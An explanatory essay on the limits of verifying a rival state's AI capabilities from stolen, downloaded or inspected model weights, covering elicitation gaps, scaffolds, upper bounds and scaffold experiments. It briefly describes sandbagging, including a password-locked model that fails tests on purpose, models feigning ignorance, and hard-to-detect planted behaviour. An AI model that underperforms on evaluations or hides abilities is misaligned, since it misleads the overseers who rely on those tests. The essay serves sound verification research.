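# Why possessing a rival's AI model weights still leaves its capabilities uncertain

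## What a copy of a model contains and what it leaves out

A large AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Its developer sets them through training, in which software runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts each number slightly until the model predicts the text well. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or consent.

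States that want to limit the most powerful AI would need to check each other's models, and a copy of the weights seems like ideal evidence. Suppose two states agree not to build a model that can independently do software tasks that take a skilled engineer more than 40 hours. One state obtains the weights of the other's newest model and tests it on several hundred tasks that engineers have already completed while being timed. The model completes half of the tasks that take a person about 25 hours, and a smaller share of the longer ones. The state must then judge whether the model is below the agreed level.

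The testers know what the model did with their software, instructions and computing budget in the weeks they had. The rival's engineers, or anyone next year with tools that don't exist yet, may get more out of the same weights. A test result therefore gives a minimum for what the model can do, and the argument over the agreement will be about how far its actual capabilities might exceed that minimum.

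The agreed level in this example is a capability line, a level of ability that the parties promise their models will not exceed. The 25 hours is a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. The same model's horizon would be shorter at an 80% success rate, so the agreement would have to name the rate. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring method, such as 500 programming exercises with automatic answer checks. A model's measured capability is its score on the benchmark under a given set-up and budget.

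### What it takes to run the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, lists only two things that a holder needs besides the weights: computing power and the architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together. The architecture is a small piece of information that a thief might even infer from the structure of the weight file.

A copy of a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it takes more hardware, because the weights have to sit in the fast memory of AI chips. Nvidia's H100, a common chip of the early 2020s, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so just loading the model requires at least 25 H100s, few enough for a state to obtain easily.

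When the model runs, software splits the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (RAND's rule of thumb is four tokens for every three words). The chips turn the tokens into numbers, combine these with the weights layer by layer, and calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the same weights.

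A bare model only produces text. Software outside the weights determines whether the model generates a hundred tokens or a hundred million, whether a computer runs the code it writes, and whether it receives any resulting error message.

### What does not come with them

That outside software is the scaffold, also called a harness. A simple one for programming gives the model a task, runs each command the model writes, pastes the output back into the text and repeats until the model outputs that the task is finished. Developers build more elaborate ones, with stored notes and several copies of the model checking each other's work. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of Big Sleep, a DeepMind system for finding security flaws that joins a language model to a code browser and a debugger. A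 state that stole only the weights would get the language model and would have to build the rest. That might not take long, because the method for building a scaffold spreads freely once people know it, as Goemans and colleagues also point out.

A copy of the weights also leaves out the instructions that the developer has learned to give the model. A new prompt format can be small enough to pass on in a few sentences of conversation, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of the know-how behind AI models. Such a format is easy to steal, but a spy who has copied only the weight file does not have it.

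Private tools and data are a harder case because even an ingenious tester cannot replace them. Goemans and colleagues use the term "asset gain" for what a model gains from resources its developers and testers lack. Their examples include undisclosed software vulnerabilities, data on non-public pathogens, and practice networks for cyberattacks that only a government can use. A rival's military could connect its model to all of these. They acknowledge that the size of the effect is very hard to estimate from outside because the assets are secret.

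A copy of the weights also leaves out the rival's full recipe for post-training, which is all the training after the first and largest phase. The recipe includes the practice problems, the scoring rules, the order of the steps, and the failed attempts. If the holder has the finished model, the weights already include the results of this training, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them. But the rival can apply the full recipe again, often through fine-tuning, which is further training of existing weights, usually for one skill and at a small fraction of the original cost. For example, a developer might train a general model on a few thousand worked examples of finding a certain kind of bug. The result is technically a new set of weights, and an agreement would have to settle whether the old model's ability includes what a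 week of fine-tuning would add.

Finally, the copy comes without chips. Twenty-five chips are enough to load the hypothetical model above, but running thousands of copies for months takes many data centers. In a forum post on why attackers might steal weights, Banerjee says that a state such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price by serving a stolen model to the public, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. The shortage of chips would also limit the state's tests of the model. A tester with few chips will not see a model's best work if that work requires very long runs or many copies trying the same problem.

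A weight file is still valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that it gives its new owner an "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research. A holder with more chips and better scaffolds than the rival could even get more from the model than its maker does. The question of what the model can do therefore has no single answer, and Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask instead what an actor with given resources could get from the model in a given time. For a treaty, that actor would normally be the rival state, and the tester has to guess its resources.

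### Getting a model to show what it can do

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. In a simple case, a tester asks a model for the answer to a long calculation and gets a wrong number, then asks it to write out each step and gets the right one, even though the weights haven't changed. The British government's AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as part science and part craft. It lists techniques ranging from better prompts and command-line access to generating many answers and keeping the best, or having several copies of the model criticize one another.

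The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what better elicitation of the same model would show. If better elicitation would raise the 25 hours in the opening example to 45, the gap is 20 hours and the verdict on the agreement reverses. Nobody can determine the gap from the first test alone, because finding it requires doing the better elicitation.

Testers also have to decide when to end an attempt. They usually limit test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, by setting a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. A budget of one million tokens is about 750,000 words, but an agent that rereads a long program at every step can use it up in an afternoon. If the budget runs out when the model is two thirds of the way to a solution, testers record a failure.

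A model may also sandbag, which means scoring below its real ability on a test, and the discussion so far assumes that it doesn't. It may sandbag because someone trained or instructed it to, or because it is inclined to. For instance, a developer could train a model to fail advanced chemistry questions unless the prompt contains a password.

### Publication, theft and inspection

The easiest way to get a rival's weights is to download them, which anyone can do if the developer has released an open-weight model. This route has become important because China has embraced such models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026. The holder gets the complete weights, normally with the architecture and the code to run them, and can openly test and fine-tune the model for years. US government testers have worked on Chinese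 models this way.

A rival decides which of its models to publish. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a state that tests only published models is not testing the most capable ones. A government could also withhold its strongest model. Anthropic, an American developer that competes with the Chinese publishers, argued in July 2026 that the most dangerous model may be one that a rival trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the debate over open weights, but its point holds regardless, because a state could not discover such a model by downloading published ones.

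A thief could obtain a rival's unpublished models, but the copy might be an older or unfinished version, probably without documentation. The thief would have to test it in secret, and could hardly accuse the rival of breaking an agreement without revealing the source of its evidence.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a state stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The closest precedents are two leaks that RAND lists, of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, and nobody has publicly tied either to a state. Anthropic quotes US Vice President JD Vance as saying in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI", but he didn't mention weights or a specific model in that remark.

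Several recent incidents resemble weight theft without being it:

- In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, which Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes as capturing a model's outputs in order to train a different model. The company that does this ends up with its own weights and not with the rival's.
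- A few contractors used Anthropic models outside their assigned work, among them Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they had obtained a key to the company's service, and nobody took weights.
- Researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported in September 2026. They were not working as a state's spies.

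The lack of a documented theft is weak evidence that none has happened, since a successful thief would keep quiet and a victim might never notice. RAND grades the protection of weights on five levels, and only the top two are meant to stop state-backed attackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of December 4 that puts both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic objects that the reviewers had no access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report of August 2026, Anthropic excludes state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws from what its safeguards cover.

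Inspection under an agreement would be the only route that involves the rival's cooperation, but it may give less access than the others because the inspector may never hold the file. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data center whose hardware and code both sides have checked. The inspected state would bring its private data there, the checks would run inside, and the other side would receive the results without seeing the data. The inspecting state wants to keep the content of its tests secret so that the rival cannot train for them, while the inspected state wants proof that the tests measure what the inspector says they measure and are not a cover for spying.

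Such a visit could supply what a stolen file lacks, because the agreement could require the rival to hand over its scaffold and documentation and to confirm that the model under test is the one in use. But the inspector would work to a negotiated timetable and budget, and could fine-tune the model only if the agreement allowed it. The facility does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues say it is not fully clear that anyone can build one, though they think a crash program might achieve workable checks on a few key data centers in about a year.

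### Why states might limit capability and not chips

Most proposals for international limits on AI avoid the measurement problem by limiting inputs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which set numerical thresholds, all in computing power. Their outright bans on training start at between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations). Limiting computing power is appealing because chips are physical objects, which Harack and colleagues argue makes them easier to place under verifiable control than data or algorithms.

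Each year, developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of computation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that pace continued, a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would, after a little over two years, permit a model that had needed 10<sup>25</sup> when the parties signed. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain the same limit on capability. Developers can also work around a cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a scheme in which a company trains a large model above the threshold, never deploys it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller one below the threshold. The paper concludes that limits on training computation will eventually have to be combined with tests of capability or checks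 on what models produce.

Input limits also tend not to cover gains from outside the weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit post-training runs above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes post-training but excludes anything that does not change the weights, such as prompting. The treaty would not restrict a better scaffold, even one that doubled the length of the tasks the model could complete.

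A capability line directly addresses what worries the parties. It does not go out of date when training becomes cheaper, and it applies equally to a model that reached its level through chips, clever methods or stolen data. A state that already holds the weights can start checking without counting anyone's chips. But a capability line does not provide a quantity that two hostile governments could measure separately and agree on. In the opening example, both the rival and a wary tester can accept all the test results and still dispute what they imply about a 40-hour line.

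## Why tests of a model prove a minimum and not a maximum

The same weights score differently in different set-ups. Let *W* be the weights and *x* a set-up, meaning one choice of scaffold, token budget, further training, and private tools or data. Then *C*(*W*, *x*) is the score the weights reach in that set-up, such as a time horizon in hours.

The date matters because it determines which set-ups exist. Nobody in 2026 can use a scaffold that someone will invent in 2028. If *X*(*t*) is the collection of set-ups that an actor could use at date *t*, then a capability line is about the quantity

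*M*(*W*, *t*) = the largest *C*(*W*, *x*) for any *x* in *X*(*t*).

Suppose the rival in the opening example could choose among 10 scaffolds, 5 token budgets, 20 recipes for fine-tuning and 4 collections of private data. That makes 4,000 set-ups, and a tester with six weeks might try 30 of them. The tester's 25 hours is the largest of those 30 scores. The largest of all 4,000 can't be smaller, but it could be much larger, and the tester can't tell how much larger from the 30 scores alone. The number of possible set-ups also grows as people publish new methods and rarely forget old ones, so *M* tends to rise over the years even if the weights don't change.

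If one of the 30 set-ups yields 41 hours, the model is above the 40-hour line, whatever the other 29 yield. If all 30 yield less than 40 hours, the tester knows only that those set-ups were not enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a tester has got the best out of a model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about the test set-up if it leaves out how the testers elicited the capability.

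Even the minimum takes care to establish. Solving one 41-hour task doesn't show that a model has a 50% time horizon of 41 hours, because estimating a success rate takes a fair number of tasks. The answers may also have been in the model's training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, notes that even one copy of a test in the training text can inflate the score. The test must also use a set-up that the rival could use. If an American agency gets 41 hours by running ten thousand copies of the model on chips that the rival can't buy, the rival can fairly object that the result shows the agency's capability rather than its own.

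### What a failed test is worth

Failures are still evidence, sometimes strong evidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strong it is for tests in which people try to draw harmful output from a model. If 520 independent attempts all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.57%, because at that rate all 520 would fail only one time in twenty. But the rate depends on the procedure as well as the model, so another procedure on the same weights has its own rate.

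Kaur calculates that a run of failures, however long, barely changes the odds that some procedure could make the model produce the output. One success that the testers can reproduce multiplies those odds by 1/ε, where ε is the chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 1%, the odds are multiplied by 100.

How strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks an ability depends on how likely the same testers would be to find the ability in a model that has it. Kaur proposes a way to measure this. The testers first run their whole campaign on a reference model that they know has the ability, and record how often they bring it out. In one of Kaur's examples, they succeed 90% of the time on capable models and get a positive result 10% of the time on models without the ability. If the campaign then fails on the rival's model, the odds that the model has the ability fall by a factor of nine. A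 tester who started at even odds would now put the probability at 10%, and after a second failed campaign at about 1%.

The second campaign counts only if it is independent, with new people who start from scratch and share no notes with the first team. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial. The arithmetic also holds only if the rival model's abilities are about as easy to elicit as the reference model's. If neither team has thought of the crucial scaffold, both will fail and the 1% figure will be badly wrong.

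If the parties set a capability limit above every existing model, which is the natural place for a limit on future development, testers have no model over the limit on which to check their methods. They can check their methods only on lesser abilities and assume that the methods work as well on greater ones.

All this assumes that the model is trying to do well. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that a model that can tell two inputs apart can always answer as if it couldn't, while a model that can't tell them apart can't pretend to. For example, a model that recognizes a subtle flaw in a program can give the same verdict on the flawed and corrected versions, just as a model that never saw the difference would.

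### Gains from outside the model

The parts of the set-up likely to matter most are the sources of what Goemans and colleagues call "non-model gains", which are improvements that need no advance in the base model. The three kinds are asset gain, described above; inference gain, which comes from using more computation while the model works; and systems gain, which comes from scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning.

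One example of inference gain is Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight Chinese model with about four billion weights. When it repeatedly combined its own candidate answers, it matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A tester who took only one answer per question would have rated it below those models.

Goemans and colleagues illustrate systems gain with Google's Big Sleep, the first language-model agent to discover a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. Google also builds the models inside such systems, but the researchers doubt that a developer would usually find the best scaffold before anyone else. They point to outside teams that have built their own systems for finding flaws, and to a Chinese state-sponsored group that in autumn 2025 built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a spying campaign.

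Their examples of asset gain are hypothetical, such as a model working with classified weapons protocols. The closest they come to a measurement is citing research in which specialized data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. They expect governments to combine their secret assets with AI models, and they see the growing number of partnerships between AI developers and defense agencies as a sign of this. A rival with no such assets would also find it hard to prove to an inspector that it has none.

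These gains also combine. In their example, an agent for cyberattacks needs a good scaffold to recognize weaknesses and a large budget to search many systems for them. A tester who varies one thing at a time can be misled. With a crude scaffold, the model might lose track of its work after a million tokens. Raising the budget to ten million would then change nothing, and the tester would conclude that computation doesn't help. But if the model had a way to keep notes, the extra nine million tokens may become useful. Goemans and colleagues add that simple tools help less as models improve, but that complex systems with many steps and tools can bring increasing returns when the underlying model is very capable. If so, the gap could grow for the models that matter most to an agreement.

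However, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that future models may finish training already competent at long independent tasks and depend less on specialized scaffolds, though they call this very uncertain. Ordinary testing would then come closer to measuring a model's maximum capability.

Some types of gain are easier to predict than others. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for inference gain, because researchers have begun to find regular curves that relate computation to performance. Systems gain is harder to extrapolate because it depends on someone having a good idea. Even the present level of asset gain is difficult to estimate.

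One objection is that the base model remains the main constraint, so all this may be secondary. Many of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, and no scaffold would have got the same result from a weak model. Goemans and colleagues largely accept this, but they answer that more actors can do dangerous things as the generally accessible level of capability rises, even if the highest level still depends on the best models. They want rules about models to continue alongside rules about the systems, companies and cloud services around them, but expect the rules about models to become relatively less useful.

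That is a reasonable answer for a government worried about criminals and terrorists. It is less useful to two states arguing over one model, because they need to know the most that model can do, and here the objection may be right. If the weights account for nearly all of a model's performance, then *M* is only slightly above what a competent tester measures, and a 25-hour result would be reassuring under a 40-hour line. Only experiments on fixed weights can settle how far *M* is above the test result.

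### An upper bound against a named adversary

The claim that tests can't give an upper bound is too strong if it means that no bound of any kind is possible. Nobody needs to know what a model could do in the hands of an imaginary actor with unlimited time. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* in fact defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound, for particular models in a particular setting. (Redwood is an American AI safety organization.)

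The testers substitute a team that is at least as dangerous for the people they are worried about. Redwood calls this team a bounding adversary. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists who would try to use a model in an attack, and each is probably more skilled. If the contractors work hard at getting the model to help and fail, a lone terrorist will probably fail too. In the notation above, the collection *X*(*t*) now includes only the set-ups one actor could use. If the testers can use all of them and search at least as well as that actor, their best score is a ceiling on what the actor could get.

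Goemans and colleagues' standard, what an actor with given resources can elicit in a given time, has the same structure. If the question is whether a team of 50 engineers with 2,000 chips could get this model past 40 hours within six months, another team with the same resources can try to answer it. The answer will still be a judgment, since the second team may miss an idea that the first would have had, but a much narrower one than a judgment about all possible set-ups.

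Redwood thinks the bound fails when the adversary is the whole research community over time. Scaffolding and post-training methods may improve radically, which would make an open-weight model more dangerous. A team of contractors can't match what everyone working on the problem will achieve over the next several years, because the team would have to make all of those people's discoveries first. The bound holds somewhat better for lone terrorists. They benefit from newly published methods, but the contractors can read the same papers and rerun the tests.

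Redwood therefore proposes forecasting improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance, treating conditions as fixed between tests. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's own secure servers, because the developer can notice if a new scaffold makes the model dangerous and restrict the model. Once the weights have been published or stolen, the same test can still reveal the danger, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

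In an arms agreement, it is unusually hard to put an upper limit on what the adversary could do with a model. Barnett and Thiergart warn that evaluators may not match a state's resources and expertise, and that a state's full capabilities are classified, so testers don't know how strong a team they need to stand in for it. Evaluators of a closed model normally have an advantage over outsiders, since they can fine-tune it and use versions without safety training. Leaked weights give attackers essentially the same access. In the opening example the tester is even worse off, because the adversary built the model, knows how it was trained and may have been working on its scaffold for a year before the tester got a copy.

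But the tester is also a state. If it has more chips than its rival, good engineers and access to the same published research, it might match what the rival can do with a given model over the next six months. It would have much less reason to be confident about the next five years. Any upper bound it sets should therefore have an expiry date, and the bound's value depends on the quality of the tester's intelligence about the rival's laboratories.

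### Reading abilities off the weights

A state with a copy of the weights can study the model's internal workings as well as its answers. It can inspect every number in the model and every intermediate result as it runs. The attempt to understand a model this way is called interpretability. Barez and colleagues say it is most necessary for tasks such as verifying that a model lacks an ability, since tests of behavior can only confirm that an ability is there.

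So far researchers have had more success at finding capabilities in a model than at ruling them out. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether an answer is correct. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that in three language models, probes measured on average 40% more factual knowledge than any method based on the models' outputs. A tester who relied on the outputs would have set the minimum too low.

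Some of this hidden knowledge may be easy to find. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered yes to every question and so scored exactly 50%. Yet the gap between its internal scores for "yes" and "no", just before it chose a word, ranked the valid cases above the invalid ones quite well (0.887, where 1 would be perfect). A holder of the weights can read those scores directly, so a copy helps here even without a probe or advanced interpretability.

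Knowing a fact takes much less ability than finishing a week of engineering work. Most current methods for tracing a model's computation explain how it produced one particular token, according to Barez and colleagues, and researchers still struggle to summarize behavior over many tokens. An agent on a 25-hour task may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens, read error messages and change its plan several times. No published method can determine a model's time horizon by inspecting its weights.

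Incomplete coverage makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a capability or mechanism. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, though one could easily exist in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers report only that they found nothing in the parts they examined. Similarly, a failed capability test supports only a report that the model failed in the set-ups the testers tried. Mahran states the limit formally, saying that a probe can show that a model lacks a distinction only if the probe preserves all of the internal state it reads.

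Careful explanations of even very small networks have turned out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe the case of networks trained on a simple algebraic task. In 2023, one team proposed an account of the method these networks had learned. Another team found it incomplete and replaced it in 2024, and a third showed in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete. The computation required makes the problem worse for large models. Preparing one of the current analysis tools for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of chip time, and according to the survey, the same work on frontier models is intractable for now.

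A more direct approach is to train one model to read another's weights without running it. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, did this with networks of about 2,000 weights. Their reading model could detect a kind of planted behavior it had never seen in training. In the easiest condition, it caught 94% of the altered networks but wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. A trillion-weight model is 500 million times larger, and Kabra and colleagues say that feeding in all the weights becomes impractical beyond a few million weights. Theoretical work has also shown that someone can plant behavior that a full inspection of the model does not find.

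Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, reach a similar position from a legal perspective. They accept that ordinary testing is often adequate for narrow limits on capability where the stakes are moderate. But they think testing can't be enough to show that a model's catastrophic capabilities stay within bounds, and that interpretability is not yet mature enough to fill the gap. They still want testers to use probes and compare a model before and after training, which requires access that outside evaluators seldom get and that a holder of the weights already has. These methods could help direct further elicitation. If a probe shows that a model internally separates right from wrong answers on problems it keeps failing, testers have good reason to retry those problems with a better set-up.

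## Experiments that change the scaffold and the tools

Researchers can find out how far a model's best performance exceeds an ordinary test score by keeping the weights fixed, changing the software around them and rerunning the same tasks. They have done this many times since 2023. The score barely moved in some experiments and rose by more than 20 percentage points in others.

### Improvements measured in training compute

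By 2023, researchers had published dozens of ways to improve a language model's performance after training, but most teams chose their own benchmarks, so the gains were hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) converted the gains into a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with computation *C* scores 50% on a benchmark, and 60% with an improvement. If an unimproved model would need computation *C′* to reach 60%, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score on this benchmark as much as training with five times the computation would.

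One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. The original model took about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to train. With its tools, it outscored OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. On those tests, the tools therefore improved the model by more than a roughly 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. But the gain depended on the task, and there was none on translation, even though one of the tools was a translator.

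Most of the improvements in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much computation as the original training. Scaffolds needed no training but could take a lot of computation to run. One scaffold, called LATS, has the model try several continuations at each step, check them and return to the most promising. GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on short programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, which puts the gain above 10, but LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

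The evidence doesn't show that gains of this size apply to everything a model does. If they did, a cap on training computation would mean little. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that the inventors of a method tend to choose benchmarks on which it does well. Most of the gains are also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. And a high figure may just mean that extra training does little for that benchmark. They estimate a gain of 1.2 million for a model that was fine-tuned on scientific papers and took a majority vote among its answers, and they concede that some of their figures look implausibly high.

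The unit also doesn't work for agents. A bare model can't operate a computer, however much computation went into its training, so there is no *C′* to compare with. Later researchers have mostly gone back to comparing success rates.

### METR's tests

METR, an American organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure such gains directly in March 2024. It did so partly because someone might steal a model's weights and improve the model after the developer had finished testing it. The researchers collected 195 tasks, ranging from repairing a broken server to answering difficult science questions. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, which METR meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

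METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 in a very simple scaffold that let the model run commands and short programs. The base version, a text predictor with no post-training, completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, completed 30%. This improvement was about as large as the one METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

Then they kept the June version and improved the scaffold. They changed the message format and added tools for editing files, browsing the web and looking at images. They also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. With all these changes, the success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Both figures have a margin of error of about six points.

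So most of the improvement came from post-training, and a thief who steals the finished model gets that improvement too. Someone who steals a copy from before post-training could test it, get 5%, and badly underestimate the model the developer will soon have. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base version, though, so better prompting might have closed some of the gap.

METR took the small gain from its work as tentative evidence that dramatic improvements are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement. It had tried only some of the known techniques and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service. METR also found that testers can easily do worse than the simplest approach. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and one based on the LangChain software library, did noticeably worse than METR's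 most basic scaffold with the same model.

In February 2026 METR returned to the question using time horizons, the measure in the opening example. Some readers had doubted its published time horizons because it used its own plain scaffolds. They expected much better results from Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had worked on extensively. METR usually used two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. In Triframe, copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them, and the software carries out the highest-rated one. A METR researcher compared ReAct with Claude Code for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex for OpenAI's GPT-5.

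Neither company's product was measurably better than the scaffold it was compared with. To see how much the comparison depended on the choice of tasks, METR recalculated the time horizons many times on random resamples of its data. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

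This may be because people mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively and can correct their mistakes, while METR's agents work alone. In the records of the runs, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes found at the last step of a plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

This is the most relevant evidence for a limit on time horizons, and it suggests that a tester with a simple, working scaffold doesn't miss much. But METR didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might be much better at using Codex. The researcher doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, but an increase of 60% would be enough to take the 25-hour model in the opening example to the 40-hour line.

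### A leaderboard that points the other way

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT reached a very different conclusion in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026). They analyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of test results for 18 models that records the accuracy and price of each run. For most benchmarks, the leaderboard has results from both a general scaffold and one designed for that benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialized scaffold reached the same accuracy for about one hundredth of the price. The team estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so choosing the right scaffold could be worth two years of progress in models.

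They also asked whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores. The benchmark and the price of the run together accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold to these improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

There are two reasons to doubt that this means a state with a copy of the weights has the less informative part of the system. First, better models usually cost more, so adjusting for price removes part of the difference between strong and weak models. Second, most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the calculation can fit each of them to that benchmark, while it has to describe each model with one number across all of them. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which also compares models and scaffolds across many benchmarks, found the reverse. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty,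 the spread between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the spread between the best and worst scaffolds.

The MIT team's finding that scaffolds affect models differently has stronger evidence behind it. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. When the leaderboard's operators moved models from the general scaffold to one designed for online research, some became cheaper and more accurate, while others became more expensive, less accurate, or both. A model that beat another in the first scaffold had only a 58% chance of also beating it in the second. On a set of scientific programming tasks, by contrast, a scaffold that has models debug their own work helped all of them.

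This complicates Kaur's proposed check, in which testers first try their methods on a reference model they know has the ability. A scaffold that brings out the ability in the reference model may hinder the rival's model.

### Why the results differ

A new scaffold looks better when it is compared with a bad one. Gundlach and colleagues say that many of their results are measured relative to one general scaffold, and that many of the others would have looked far more impressive against a baseline without tools. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an extreme case in which a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. METR started from scaffolds that already worked, so it had less room to improve on them.

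Some of the published differences are probably due to chance. An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed, and Liu and Han point out that most comparisons ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. They ran seven models in Claude Code, in a similar product called OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and they also repeated runs without changing anything. Their main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repairs to real software. On its 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

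Liu and Han did find a few differences that look real. With Qwen3.8-27B, a small Chinese model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below competing scaffolds on the larger set of easier tasks, probably because it did not resume responses that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another Chinese model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. An American agency that tested both models only in OpenCode would have underrated Qwen3.8-27B.

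The kind of task matters too. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA's questions, with predictions published in advance. Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in ReAct and 84% in a scaffold that gives planning, acting and checking to separate copies of the model. These figures exclude attempts spoiled by a software fault. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the largest gap between scaffolds for Opus from 28 points to 14. The largest gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

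Starace acknowledges that the experiment changed the tools along with the scaffold. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds both had a search tool and a text editor. Those two helped Opus by almost the same amount, so the tools may account for much of the improvement. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning, the working they write out before answering, so a scaffold that forces them to plan may have helped more than it normally would.

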